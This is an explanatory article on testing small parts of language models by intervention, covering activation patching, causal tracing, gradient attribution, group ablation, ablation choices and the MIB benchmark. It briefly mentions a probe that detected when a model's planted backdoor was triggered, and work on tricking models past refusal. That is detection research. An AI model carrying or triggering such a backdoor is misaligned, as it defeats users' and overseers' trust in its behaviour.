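# Testing a small part of a neural network by intervention, without explaining the whole

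## What does it mean to test one part of a model instead of explaining the whole?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Its most demanding goal is full reverse-engineering, which means describing all or nearly all of a network's computation in terms people can follow. Nobody has done this for a large language model. Researchers can, however, change one small part of a running model and measure whether a particular behaviour changes, much as a mechanic without a car's wiring diagram can pull a fuse to see which lights go out. The resulting finding is local, meaning that it concerns only the part and behaviour tested, and it can be right even if the rest of the network remains unexplained.

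### The parts of a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. At every token position it maintains a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer has an attention block, which computes a vector from the stream and adds it to the stream, and then an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which does the same with the updated stream:

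stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything earlier blocks contributed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as central in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because it lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from individual components. (The sum leaves out some rescaling between blocks, which is close to multiplying by a constant for any given input.) After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities.

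An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. For the current position, a head computes a weight for each position it can draw on, takes the weighted average of vectors computed at those positions, and adds a transformed version to the current position's stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that separate weight matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies from there. An experimenter can therefore change one without changing the other.

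The MLP block processes each position separately. It contains many neurons, each with an input vector and an output vector. A neuron's activation is a number that depends on how well the stream matches the neuron's input vector, and the block's output is the sum of the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Silencing a neuron removes its fixed output vector from that sum. In some newer models, the MLP block has many alternative versions, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

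All these vectors and matrices are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each input.

Researchers also work with directions, which are fixed vectors in the space of activations and don't correspond to any single piece of the architecture. A direction's dot product with the residual stream measures how strongly the direction is present, and an experimenter can add more of it or subtract it. Directions became popular because many individual neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

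A component is any part of the model that a researcher can alter by itself, from one weight to a whole block. A region is a small set of components that researchers select and test together.

A full reverse-engineering would explain each of these parts and how they combine. It would predict behaviour on untried inputs, and it could show that a model lacks some capability, which testing outputs alone cannot do. Researchers disagree about whether this is achievable and whether safety work needs it. Barez and colleagues report that even advocates of full reverse-engineering accept that current tools fall far short.

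### The form of a local causal claim

A local test aims at a statement of this form: altering region R in manner I changes behaviour B by some amount on inputs from distribution D. The amount is an average difference:

effect = average over inputs from D of (score with the network intact − score with R altered by I)

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, explains the technique with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The claim "layer 8 looks up the city" leaves most of the terms unspecified. A complete version might define them as follows. R is the output of the layer-8 MLP block at the last token of "Colosseum". I is activation patching, which here replaces that output with the one the same block produces on "The Louvre is in", while the rest of the network computes as usual. The two prompts form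 a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one relevant respect and have different correct answers. B is the preference for "Rome" over "Paris", measured by the logit difference, the gap between the two scores. The amount is, say, a fall from 5 to 1. D is a set of two hundred landmark prompts with the same wording, each paired with a landmark in another city.

Each of these choices changes what the experimenter learns. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching in activations from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find where the model represents the language of the text, but might not affect the lookup of the city. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country would find which parts of the model determine the kind of answer it gives. Setting the block's output to zero is less specific, because it worsens the model's performance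 if the block matters for any of these things.

The choice of D is easy to overlook. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring facts stored in language models, reports a test of causal tracing, a patching method for finding the layer whose restored activity brings back a fact. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the method pointed to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". A study that tried only one of these sentences could have confidently named a layer that was wrong for the other two.

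People tend to conclude more from even a fully specified claim than it supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, use the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If replacing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, the experimenter can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that this is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model. The effect also doesn't show what the layer does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role, because the same drop in performance can fit several accounts of what a component does.

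Going from "altering R changes B" to "the model produces B through R" requires extra assumptions. In *Position*, which argues for stating such assumptions openly, Lin and Liu (2026) list some for activation patching: that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, and that the patch does not activate circuits that are normally dormant. If a patch does activate a dormant circuit, it is still true that altering R changed B, but we can no longer conclude that the model normally produces B through R. Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers of their own choosing and found that none had a section setting out its assumptions, though six discussed some in part. They also found no such section in a larger sample of thirty papers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would hardly reveal one.

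### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

A region is necessary for a behaviour if removing the region makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if, in a run where the behaviour had broken down, restoring only the region's original activity brings the behaviour back. It is selective if altering it changes the target behaviour much more than it changes other behaviours.

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. Suppose the right answer requires two components, A and B, together, as in an AND gate. Removing either one breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. In an OR gate, either component is enough by itself. Restoring A or B brings the answer back, so each is sufficient, but removing just one has no effect. Real models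 contain both arrangements. For instance, some attention heads take over when an experimenter removes the heads that usually perform a task.

The table gives invented results for three regions and the landmark task. The intact model scores 100 on both the landmark task and a control task, simple arithmetic. In the run with the wrong landmark, it scores 0 on the landmark task.

| Region | Landmark score, region removed | Landmark score, only the region restored | Arithmetic score, region removed | Has | Lacks |
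| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 20 | 10 | 97 | necessity, selectivity | sufficiency |
| Q | 95 | 90 | 98 | sufficiency | necessity |
| R | 15 | 85 | 25 | necessity, sufficiency | selectivity |

Region R shows why the control task matters. The extreme case is the residual stream at the final position after the last layer. Every prediction passes through it, so removing it destroys the answer and restoring it brings the answer back exactly. It would pass tests of necessity and sufficiency for any behaviour, so finding it would teach an experimenter nothing about landmarks.

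Barez and colleagues turn the three properties into scores. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of the score after removal to the intact score, which gives 0.80 for P and 0.05 for Q. Selectivity, which they call "specificity", is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and all the controls. This gives 80/83, or 0.96, for P and 85/160, or 0.53, for R. Q scores 5/7, or 0.71, even though removing it had little effect, so the ratio means little unless the size of the effect is reported with it.

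Their sufficiency score is also stricter than restoring a region in a broken run. It replaces everything outside the region with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour survives. In a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely. Restoring the neuron's original activation in a run on random words is enough to bring "Prize" back, since that activation already reflects what the head copied. Under the stricter test the neuron by itself would fail, because it would receive a reference value instead of the copied information. So a region that passes the restoration test may be only the last step of the computation that produces the behaviour.

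### Three claims behind the word "localized"

A claim that a fact or skill is localized in some region of a model may mean that the information can be read from the region, that altering the region's activity changes the behaviour, or that editing its weights changes the behaviour within limits. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

The standard evidence that information can be read from a region is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the region's activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the information is present. The model may still not use it, since activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. Similarly, Hu and colleagues note that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual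 system, yet only some of those representations predict how people categorise. A probe may also do badly on a region that matters because the probe is too simple for the form in which the region encodes the information. Probes can still serve as alarms, which work whether or not the model uses the signal. Barez and colleagues describe one that detected, with near-perfect accuracy, when a model's planted backdoor had been triggered.

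The claim about activity is the local causal claim described above. Probing alone cannot test it, so an intervention is necessary.

An edited weight acts on every input from then on, whereas a patch lasts for one run and acts at chosen token positions. A claim about an edit therefore has to include that its effects stay within bounds. For example, an edit that makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris should hold under many phrasings without changing where the model places the Louvre, or anything else it does. An edit's success does not show that the fact was stored at the edited location. The edit can succeed in a place that has no part in the normal computation, because a later layer can add a vector large enough to outweigh whatever came before. Causal results also do not reliably identify the best place to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports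 that the correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another.

### From lesions to language models

This reasoning is much older than neural networks. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca connected a patient's loss of speech with damage to the left frontal lobe, and researchers have used lesions as evidence about brain function ever since. Geneticists reason the same way when they knock out a single gene in a mouse and look for what the mouse has lost. If the mouse stays healthy, that does not prove that the gene does nothing, because a related gene may compensate for its loss.

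Neuroscientists later learned to silence a region briefly instead of destroying it, and the two methods did not always give the same result. Hu and colleagues recount that in zebra finches, silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, while a permanent lesion causes only a passing deficit. Sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so the immediate effect overstates what the region itself contributes. In mice, when experimenters briefly silenced a motor-planning area in one hemisphere, its activity recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, its activity did not recover before the time came to move. Either side could maintain the plan, a redundancy that a lesion on one side would not have revealed.

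The idea came to language model research from statistics, where causal mediation analysis is used to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, an intermediate variable with its own effect on the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI.

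One of the prompts Vig and colleagues used was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in the ratio, roughly a 93-fold increase. To measure how much of this effect passed through a component, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set the component to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". Activation patching measures the resulting change, which they called the indirect effect. They also did the reverse, changing the word while holding the component at its old value, to see how much of the effect bypassed it. These comparisons are possible because a model can be run repeatedly on the same sentence, whereas a patient in a clinical trial can't both take a drug and not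 take it.

In the smallest standard GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, setting 10 heads matched the effect of setting all 144, and the first six that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. A version of the model with random weights showed no such concentration, so the concentration came from training. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, which is part of why 10 could match the full effect. For neurons, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. But the neuron tests used prompts that named a profession outright, while the attention tests required the model to work out whom a pronoun referred to, so the difference in location may be due as much to the prompts as to the kind of component.

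## How is a candidate region found?

Vig and colleagues could test every attention head in the smallest standard GPT-2 because it has only 144 of them. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, has 1,200 heads and about 307,000 MLP neurons, so patching each neuron on a single pair of prompts would take about 307,000 model runs. Most search methods are designed to avoid that much computation. Some replace the direct test with a measurement that takes less computation, and others test many components at once.

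### Comparing activity on two kinds of task

In brain imaging, a localizer is a short preliminary scan that finds a region in each participant's brain before the main experiment. To find language areas, for example, researchers have people read sentences and then lists of made-up words, and select the spots that respond more to the sentences. The same procedure works on a language model. The experimenter runs the model on two sets of prompts and scores each component by

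contrast = mean activation on the target task − mean activation on the comparison task

usually after dividing by how much the activation varies between prompts. The highest-scoring 1%, say, become the candidate region. This is cheap, since one ordinary run per prompt scores every component in the model.

Which neurons the contrast selects depends largely on the comparison task. Sentences differ from made-up words in grammar, in meaning and in how familiar the tokens are, so a neuron that responds only to familiar tokens would also score well. Zhang and colleagues describe one application in which researchers compared MLP neurons' average activation on texts in opposite styles, such as positive and negative. The researchers took the neurons that were more active for one style as candidates for switching off.

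Zhang and colleagues recommend such comparisons only for a first screening. A strongly active neuron may have no effect on the output, because a later layer can cancel what it adds. The method can also miss components that matter. They stay inactive if the prompts don't elicit the behaviour, and they show no contrast if both tasks need them equally.

### Patching components one at a time

Activation patching measures the effect itself, as in the Colosseum example. Let F be the score on one prompt of a minimal pair, usually the logit difference, and let õ be the value that component o takes on the other prompt. The patching effect is

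ΔF(o) = F(with o set to õ) − F(with o left alone)

Copying a component's activation from the run with the wrong landmark into the run with the right one tests whether the component is necessary, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. Either way, testing N components takes N patched runs for each pair of prompts, plus one ordinary run on each prompt.

Researchers can also patch a single edge, which is a connection between two components. This makes the search more precise but much longer. ACDC, an automated method, goes through the edges and removes each one if doing so keeps the score within a set tolerance. The components and edges that remain are called the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, reports that the search takes one run per candidate edge.

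Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that needs no second prompt. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find where a model retrieves facts. For example, a model should complete a prompt about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The experimenter stores the activations from a normal run, then adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle", say from 0.80 to 0.10. The experimenter repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the stored activation at one layer and one token position. If restoring an activation raises the probability to 0.55, its indirect effect is 0.45. A full map of a 48-layer model on a ten-token prompt takes 480 restored runs. Zhang and colleagues report that Meng and colleagues' maps pointed to early MLP blocks at the subject's tokens and later attention blocks at the last token.

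Noise is convenient, but it can give components values they would never take on real text. For this reason, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of search methods, patches from a second prompt instead. Another weakness of causal tracing is that the layer it picks can change with the wording of the sentence, as the Eiffel Tower example in the previous section showed.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

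The gradient of F with respect to a component tells us how quickly the score changes as that component's activation begins to change. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the size of the proposed change:

estimated ΔF(o) = (gradient of F at the original value of o) · (õ − o)

If o is a vector, the multiplication is a dot product. A single backward run, which works from the output back through the network, computes the gradients for all components. Each pair of prompts therefore requires two forward runs and one backward run, regardless of how many components the model has.

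The estimate would be exact if the score changed linearly with the activation a. Suppose the score is max(0, a − 1) and patching lowers a from 2.0 to 0.5. The score falls from 1.0 to 0, so the true change is −1.0. The gradient at a = 2.0 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −1.5, which is too large because the score stops falling once a reaches 1. The error is worse for the opposite patch. Raising a from 0.5 to 2.0 increases the score by 1.0, but the gradient at 0.5 is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the search would discard a component that matters.

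A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two values. In the example, the gradient is 1 for two thirds of the way and 0 for the rest, so the full average gives the right answer, 2/3 × (−1.5) = −1.0. Averaging at the midpoints of five equal steps gives −0.9. The results are less exact in a whole model, partly because the usual version moves the entire input gradually from one prompt to the other rather than changing one component at a time. Mueller and colleagues use five steps, which takes about five times as much computation. Another version interpolates the activations of each layer in turn, so the computation also grows with the number of layers.

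*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) measures how large these errors can be. For one attention head in layer 4 of GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. On a task in which GPT-2 must produce a number greater than a given one, attribution patching recovered 70.1% of the five heads ranked highest by activation patching. Integrated gradients with ten steps raised this only to 73.0%, while a correction that also uses the curvature of the score reached 83.2%.

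A gradient search therefore produces candidates. Before making a causal claim about them, the experimenter still has to alter them and measure what happens.

### Testing components in groups

Direct tests take much less computation if only a few components have strong effects. Group testing originated in the 1940s as a way to screen blood. A laboratory mixes many samples, tests the mixture, and tests the individual samples only if the mixture is positive. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) apply the idea to language models in their MECHARULE system. Its units are single coordinates of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, not MLP neurons as defined earlier.

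For arithmetic, MECHARULE takes problems that the model normally answers correctly and ablates a large group of units together by setting them to average values. If the group flips too few answers, judged by whether the upper confidence limit on the share is below 20%, the search discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and tests each half, continuing until it reaches single units. Finding k strong units among N candidates takes on the order of

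k log(N/k) + k

group ablations, where k is much smaller than N. With 40 strong units among 43,008, and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives about 440, though the true count may be a few times higher because the formula leaves out a constant factor.

The guarantee requires any group that contains a strong unit to test above the threshold, because the search discards every unit in a group that tests below it. Groups without a strong unit must also test below the threshold. If they don't, the search still finds the strong units but uses extra runs on branches that contain none.

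Sovrano and colleagues found groups that behave in the required way. In layer 4 of Qwen2-7B, a language model from Alibaba, ablating 475 units reduced accuracy from 100% to at most 1%. Ablating one half of those units left accuracy above 80%, while ablating the other half reduced it to at most 1%. Ablating a single unit in that second half was enough to reduce accuracy to at most 3%.

To check what the search missed, the researchers also ablated every candidate unit one at a time where this was feasible. MECHARULE found 129 of the 133 units (97.0%) whose ablation flipped at least half of the answers, using 2.14% as many ablations. Among all units above the 20% threshold, it found 791 of 1,198 (66.0%). It was much worse at finding units whose ablation corrects wrong answers. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, it found 120 of 160 units whose ablation broke correct answers, but only 11 of 168 whose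 ablation corrected wrong ones. Ablating a large group rarely corrects an answer even if ablating one member would, so the first condition fails.

MECHARULE selects candidate units with integrated gradients and then tests them by ablation, but the two stages gave different locations for arithmetic in Qwen2-7B. Of the 50 units with the highest gradient scores, 37 were in layer 27 and none were in layers 3 or 4. Of the 50 with the strongest effects under ablation, 42 were in layers 3 and 4. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that gradient scores favour components close to the output. The methods also intervened differently, since the ablations applied only while the model was writing its answer. Testing only the 50 units with the highest gradient scores would still have missed most of the units with the strongest effects.

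MECHARULE avoided this by keeping a very long list. For the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the list included all 43,008 units of this kind in the model (28 layers of 1,536), so the gradient stage excluded nothing. When Sovrano and colleagues limited the list to 25,000 gradient-scored components, they could later find rules for only 24 units, down from 37.

### Why single scores mislead about sets

A region usually has several members, and the obvious way to choose them is to score every component singly and keep the best. This works if effects add up. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do by patching pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 and computing

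interaction = effect of both together − effect of the first − effect of the second

The result was positive for some pairs and negative for others. One cause is compensation. Two heads that can replace each other may both score zero when each is tested alone, like the components of the OR gate described earlier.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Heads called name movers normally copy the name to the output, and backup heads take over if an experimenter removes the name movers. Under ordinary patching, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14, which would lead an experimenter to select the wrong group. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held later components at their normal values to stop them compensating, the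 name movers scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

Testing every possible set is infeasible, since 144 heads form about 770 trillion sets of ten. A greedy search is more practical. It starts with the best single component, then repeatedly adds whichever component improves the set most. Selecting S of N components this way takes NS − S(S + 1)/2 interventions, each over the whole dataset. For 40% of the 384 heads in GPT-2 Medium, that is about 47,000 interventions, compared with 384 for scoring each head separately.

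A learned mask reduces the cost by turning the choice into an optimization problem. Yan and colleagues give each component a number m between 0 and 1 and use the mixture

(1 − m) × activation as computed + m × activation from the other prompt

in its place. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together to increase the effect on the behaviour. One penalty, proportional to the sum of the m values, keeps the set small. Another, proportional to the sum of m(1 − m), pushes each value towards 0 or 1, and the components that end above 0.5 form the region. Each training step needs a forward and a backward run, whatever the number of components.

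Yan and colleagues compared these searches on gender bias, using sentences such as "The technician told the customer that she". They measured how much patching a set of heads changed the model's relative preference for a stereotyped continuation over an anti-stereotyped one. With 40% of GPT-2 Medium's heads, the greedy search scored 0.237 in 357 minutes, the mask 0.233 in under 2 minutes, and single scoring 0.205 in about 3 minutes. In Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, adding more of the best single heads lowered the set's score from 0.450 with 10% of the heads to 0.366 with 40%. The best of 1,000 random sets scored 0.418 at 40%. These figures come from only 44 sentences, and single scoring beat the mask at 10%, so they are stronger evidence that single scoring can fail than that masks always win.

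Optimization can exploit weaknesses in the measure. When Yan and colleagues searched individual MLP outputs in GPT-2 Medium, the mask's score reached about 68 million with 5% of them, compared with 103 for single scoring. The measure is a ratio of probabilities, so it can grow this much if one probability falls almost to zero. Such a high score may reflect the model being pushed into an abnormal state more than how it normally handles gender.

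The following table shows how much compute each search takes for one prompt or pair of prompts. The example uses a 24-layer model with 384 heads and a ten-token prompt.

| Method | Cost for N components | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity contrast | 1 forward run | 1 |
| Activation patching | N + 2 forward runs | 386 |
| Causal tracing | layers × tokens + 2 forward runs | 242 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward runs, 1 backward | 3 |
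| Integrated gradients, five steps | about 5 forward runs, 5 backward | about 10 |
| Learned mask | 1 forward and 1 backward run per training step | does not depend on N |
| Group testing | on the order of k log₂(N/k) + k ablations | about 36 if 5 heads are strong |

### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

Researchers long tested new search methods with their own tasks and measures, which made the results hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to give everyone the same prompts, the same second prompt for each patch, and a hidden test set. Its four tasks are the one with Mary and John, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and school science questions in an easier and a harder set. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, and a small model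 trained to contain a known circuit.

The main track ranks methods for finding circuits. To test a circuit, MIB replaces everything outside it with activations from the second prompt and computes

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (intact model's score − score with everything replaced)

where the score is the logit difference. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the intact model's preference. MIB repeats the test at sizes from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them and plots faithfulness against size. One summary, CPR, is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. For the model with a known circuit, the measure is the chance that a true edge outranks a false one, where guessing gives 0.5.

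These are some of the results from Mueller and colleagues. All columns but the last show CMD.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Harder science, Llama | Known circuit (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
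| Integrated gradients over inputs, edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask, edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across both summaries. Activation patching did badly outside GPT-2, even though it computes each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. The method is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and it scores edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Whole components did poorly partly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges.

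A second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in addition. If an experimenter takes the carry from 30 + 47, where there is none, and patches it into 17 + 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method learned directions in the activations by training on such swaps. For the carry, it produced the predicted answer 66% of the time at the best layer of Llama and 37% at the best layer of Gemma. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to split activations into more interpretable features without being trained to find any particular quantity. Their features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activations.

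Later entries improved on the circuit results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB's hidden test set. One team averaged the scores of four search methods, which raised CPR for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task to 2.43, from 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team dropped edges whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse on multiple choice in Llama, scoring 0.45 against 0.14 for integrated gradients over inputs. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, and many entries covered only some of the models and tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported much larger gains in CPR, of 45.9% to 343.0% over the next-best method.

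But a higher CPR does not necessarily mean a better account of the model. A value of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over sizes, favored the right answer more than twice as strongly as the intact model. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that normally suppress that answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such overshooting in the circuits from *Matryoshka attribution*. Their own method, which learns which sets of components to patch together, beat those circuits on CMD, a metric that penalizes overshooting.

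The choice of measure matters even more in a search for a small region. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that CPR and CMD give circuits with 1–2% of the components no more weight than circuits with 50–51%, a size at which nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour. Faithfulness also tests only sufficiency, so a circuit can score well without being necessary. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) notes that a search can produce the right circuit among its candidates and still fail if the score used to choose among them ranks another higher.

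## What happens when the region is switched off or altered?

The simplest way to test a candidate component, such as a neuron or attention head, is to switch it off. Later layers still receive some value from it, so the experimenter has to choose that value, and the choice can change the measured effect several-fold.

### Four ways to remove a component

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on another input, chosen at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add a fourth method, optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model:

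a* = the constant a that minimizes the average of L(predictions with the component set to a, predictions of the intact model)

Here L measures how far apart two predictions are, and the average is over the inputs of one task. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

Setting a neuron to 0 and setting it to its mean test different things. Suppose that a neuron's activation is about 5 on every input. It gives later layers no information about the input, but those layers were trained with its constant contribution in place. Setting the neuron to 0 could therefore ruin the model's answers, while setting it to its mean would change almost nothing. The damage from setting it to 0 wouldn't show that the neuron carries information about the input.

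| Method | Value imposed | Question it answers | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | What does the component's whole output contribute, including any constant part? | 0 may be far from the component's usual values |
| Mean | Average over many inputs | What does its variation between inputs contribute? | Possibly no input produces the average |
| Resample | Value on a random input | What happens if it carries information about the wrong input? | The result depends on the draw |
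| Optimal | Least damaging constant | How well could the model do without the component's information? | Each component and task needs its own optimization |

An ablation deletes information that later layers need. It may also give those layers false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Suppose a component carries the city where the Colosseum is located. Replacing its value with the one from a prompt about the Louvre removes "Rome" but also supplies "Paris", which can do more harm than supplying nothing. The new value can also contradict what other components supply, so that later layers receive combinations of values that never occurred in training.

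Optimal ablation replaces the region's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. No other method that ignores the current input can reduce spoofing further, because every such method uses either one constant or a random choice among constants, and the average loss over several constants cannot be lower than the loss for the best one. For example, if the values −1, 0 and 2 give losses of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, choosing among them with equal probability gives an average loss of 0.5, while optimal ablation gives 0.2 or less.

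For the median component on the Mary and John task in GPT-2, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. So for a typical component, most of the damage from the older methods came from the replacement values they used rather than from the missing information.

Patching from the other prompt in a minimal pair also limits spoofing, because the two prompts are nearly identical. Li and Janson found that optimal ablation ranked components much as this kind of patching did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. But patching requires a suitable partner for every prompt, and for many behaviours nobody knows how to construct one.

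### A common scale for interventions

When a minimal pair is available, it offers a way to compare all these methods. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe each intervention on a neuron by a number λ, its dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter imposes on the neuron, m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the original and partner prompts, and Δ is the neuron's value on the partner prompt minus its value on the original. For example, if the neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, then m = 2.5 and Δ = 1 − 4 = −3.

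| Intervention on the true statement | v | λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 2.5 | 0 |
| Mean ablation, if the average over the dataset is 2 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Swap with the partner | 1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.67 |

Only a dose of 0 favours neither answer. When the statement is true, zeroing this neuron moves it past that point and past the opposite case, leaving it further towards "false" than a real false statement does. When the statement is false, the original value is 1 and the partner's is 4, so Δ is +3 and zero ablation has a dose of +1.67. Zeroing then strengthens the signal that the experimenter meant to remove.

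Mean ablation comes closer to neutral on average, but not for every pair. If a neuron's values on a pair are 2.6 and 2.4, imposing a mean of 2 gives a dose of −5 because the two values are so close. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. In GPT-2, mean ablation of one name mover from the Mary and John task gave doses outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for another name mover. Resampling from an equal mix of true and false statements is roughly equivalent to leaving the neuron alone half the time and swapping its value the other half, at random.

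Ahmad and colleagues developed the scale while studying how models judge statements. They gave four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) pairs of statements to label true or false. The statements in each pair differed only in the asserted detail, such as the name of a city. The score was the margin, which is the average logit for forms of the right word minus the average for forms of the wrong one. A single MLP neuron in layer 18 strongly influenced the margin in Llama, as did a pair of neurons in each of the other models. Swapping these neurons' values between the two statements in a pair lowered their total margin by 52.7% in Llama, 53.9% in Gemma, 54.9% in Qwen and 56.6% in Mistral.

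A swap removes the neurons' original signal and also inserts the opposite one, so the roughly 50% fall in the margin overstates their share of the verdict. Swapping the entire final residual stream would reverse the margin, turning Llama's 7.78 into −7.78, a fall of 200%. The neurons therefore account for about a quarter of the effect of a complete swap. That is a lot for one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand, but the combined margin still favoured the right answers in all four models after these neurons were swapped.

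### Why removing a component may show nothing

If two attention heads can each supply the right answer, like the components of the OR gate described earlier, removing only one has no visible effect on the output. This is simple redundancy, in which neither head has to change what it does when the other is removed.

Compensation occurs when other components' outputs change after an ablation and offset part of its effect. Researchers measure it by comparing an attention head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the right answer's logit without further processing by later layers, with how far that logit falls when they ablate the head. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the logit falls by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5.

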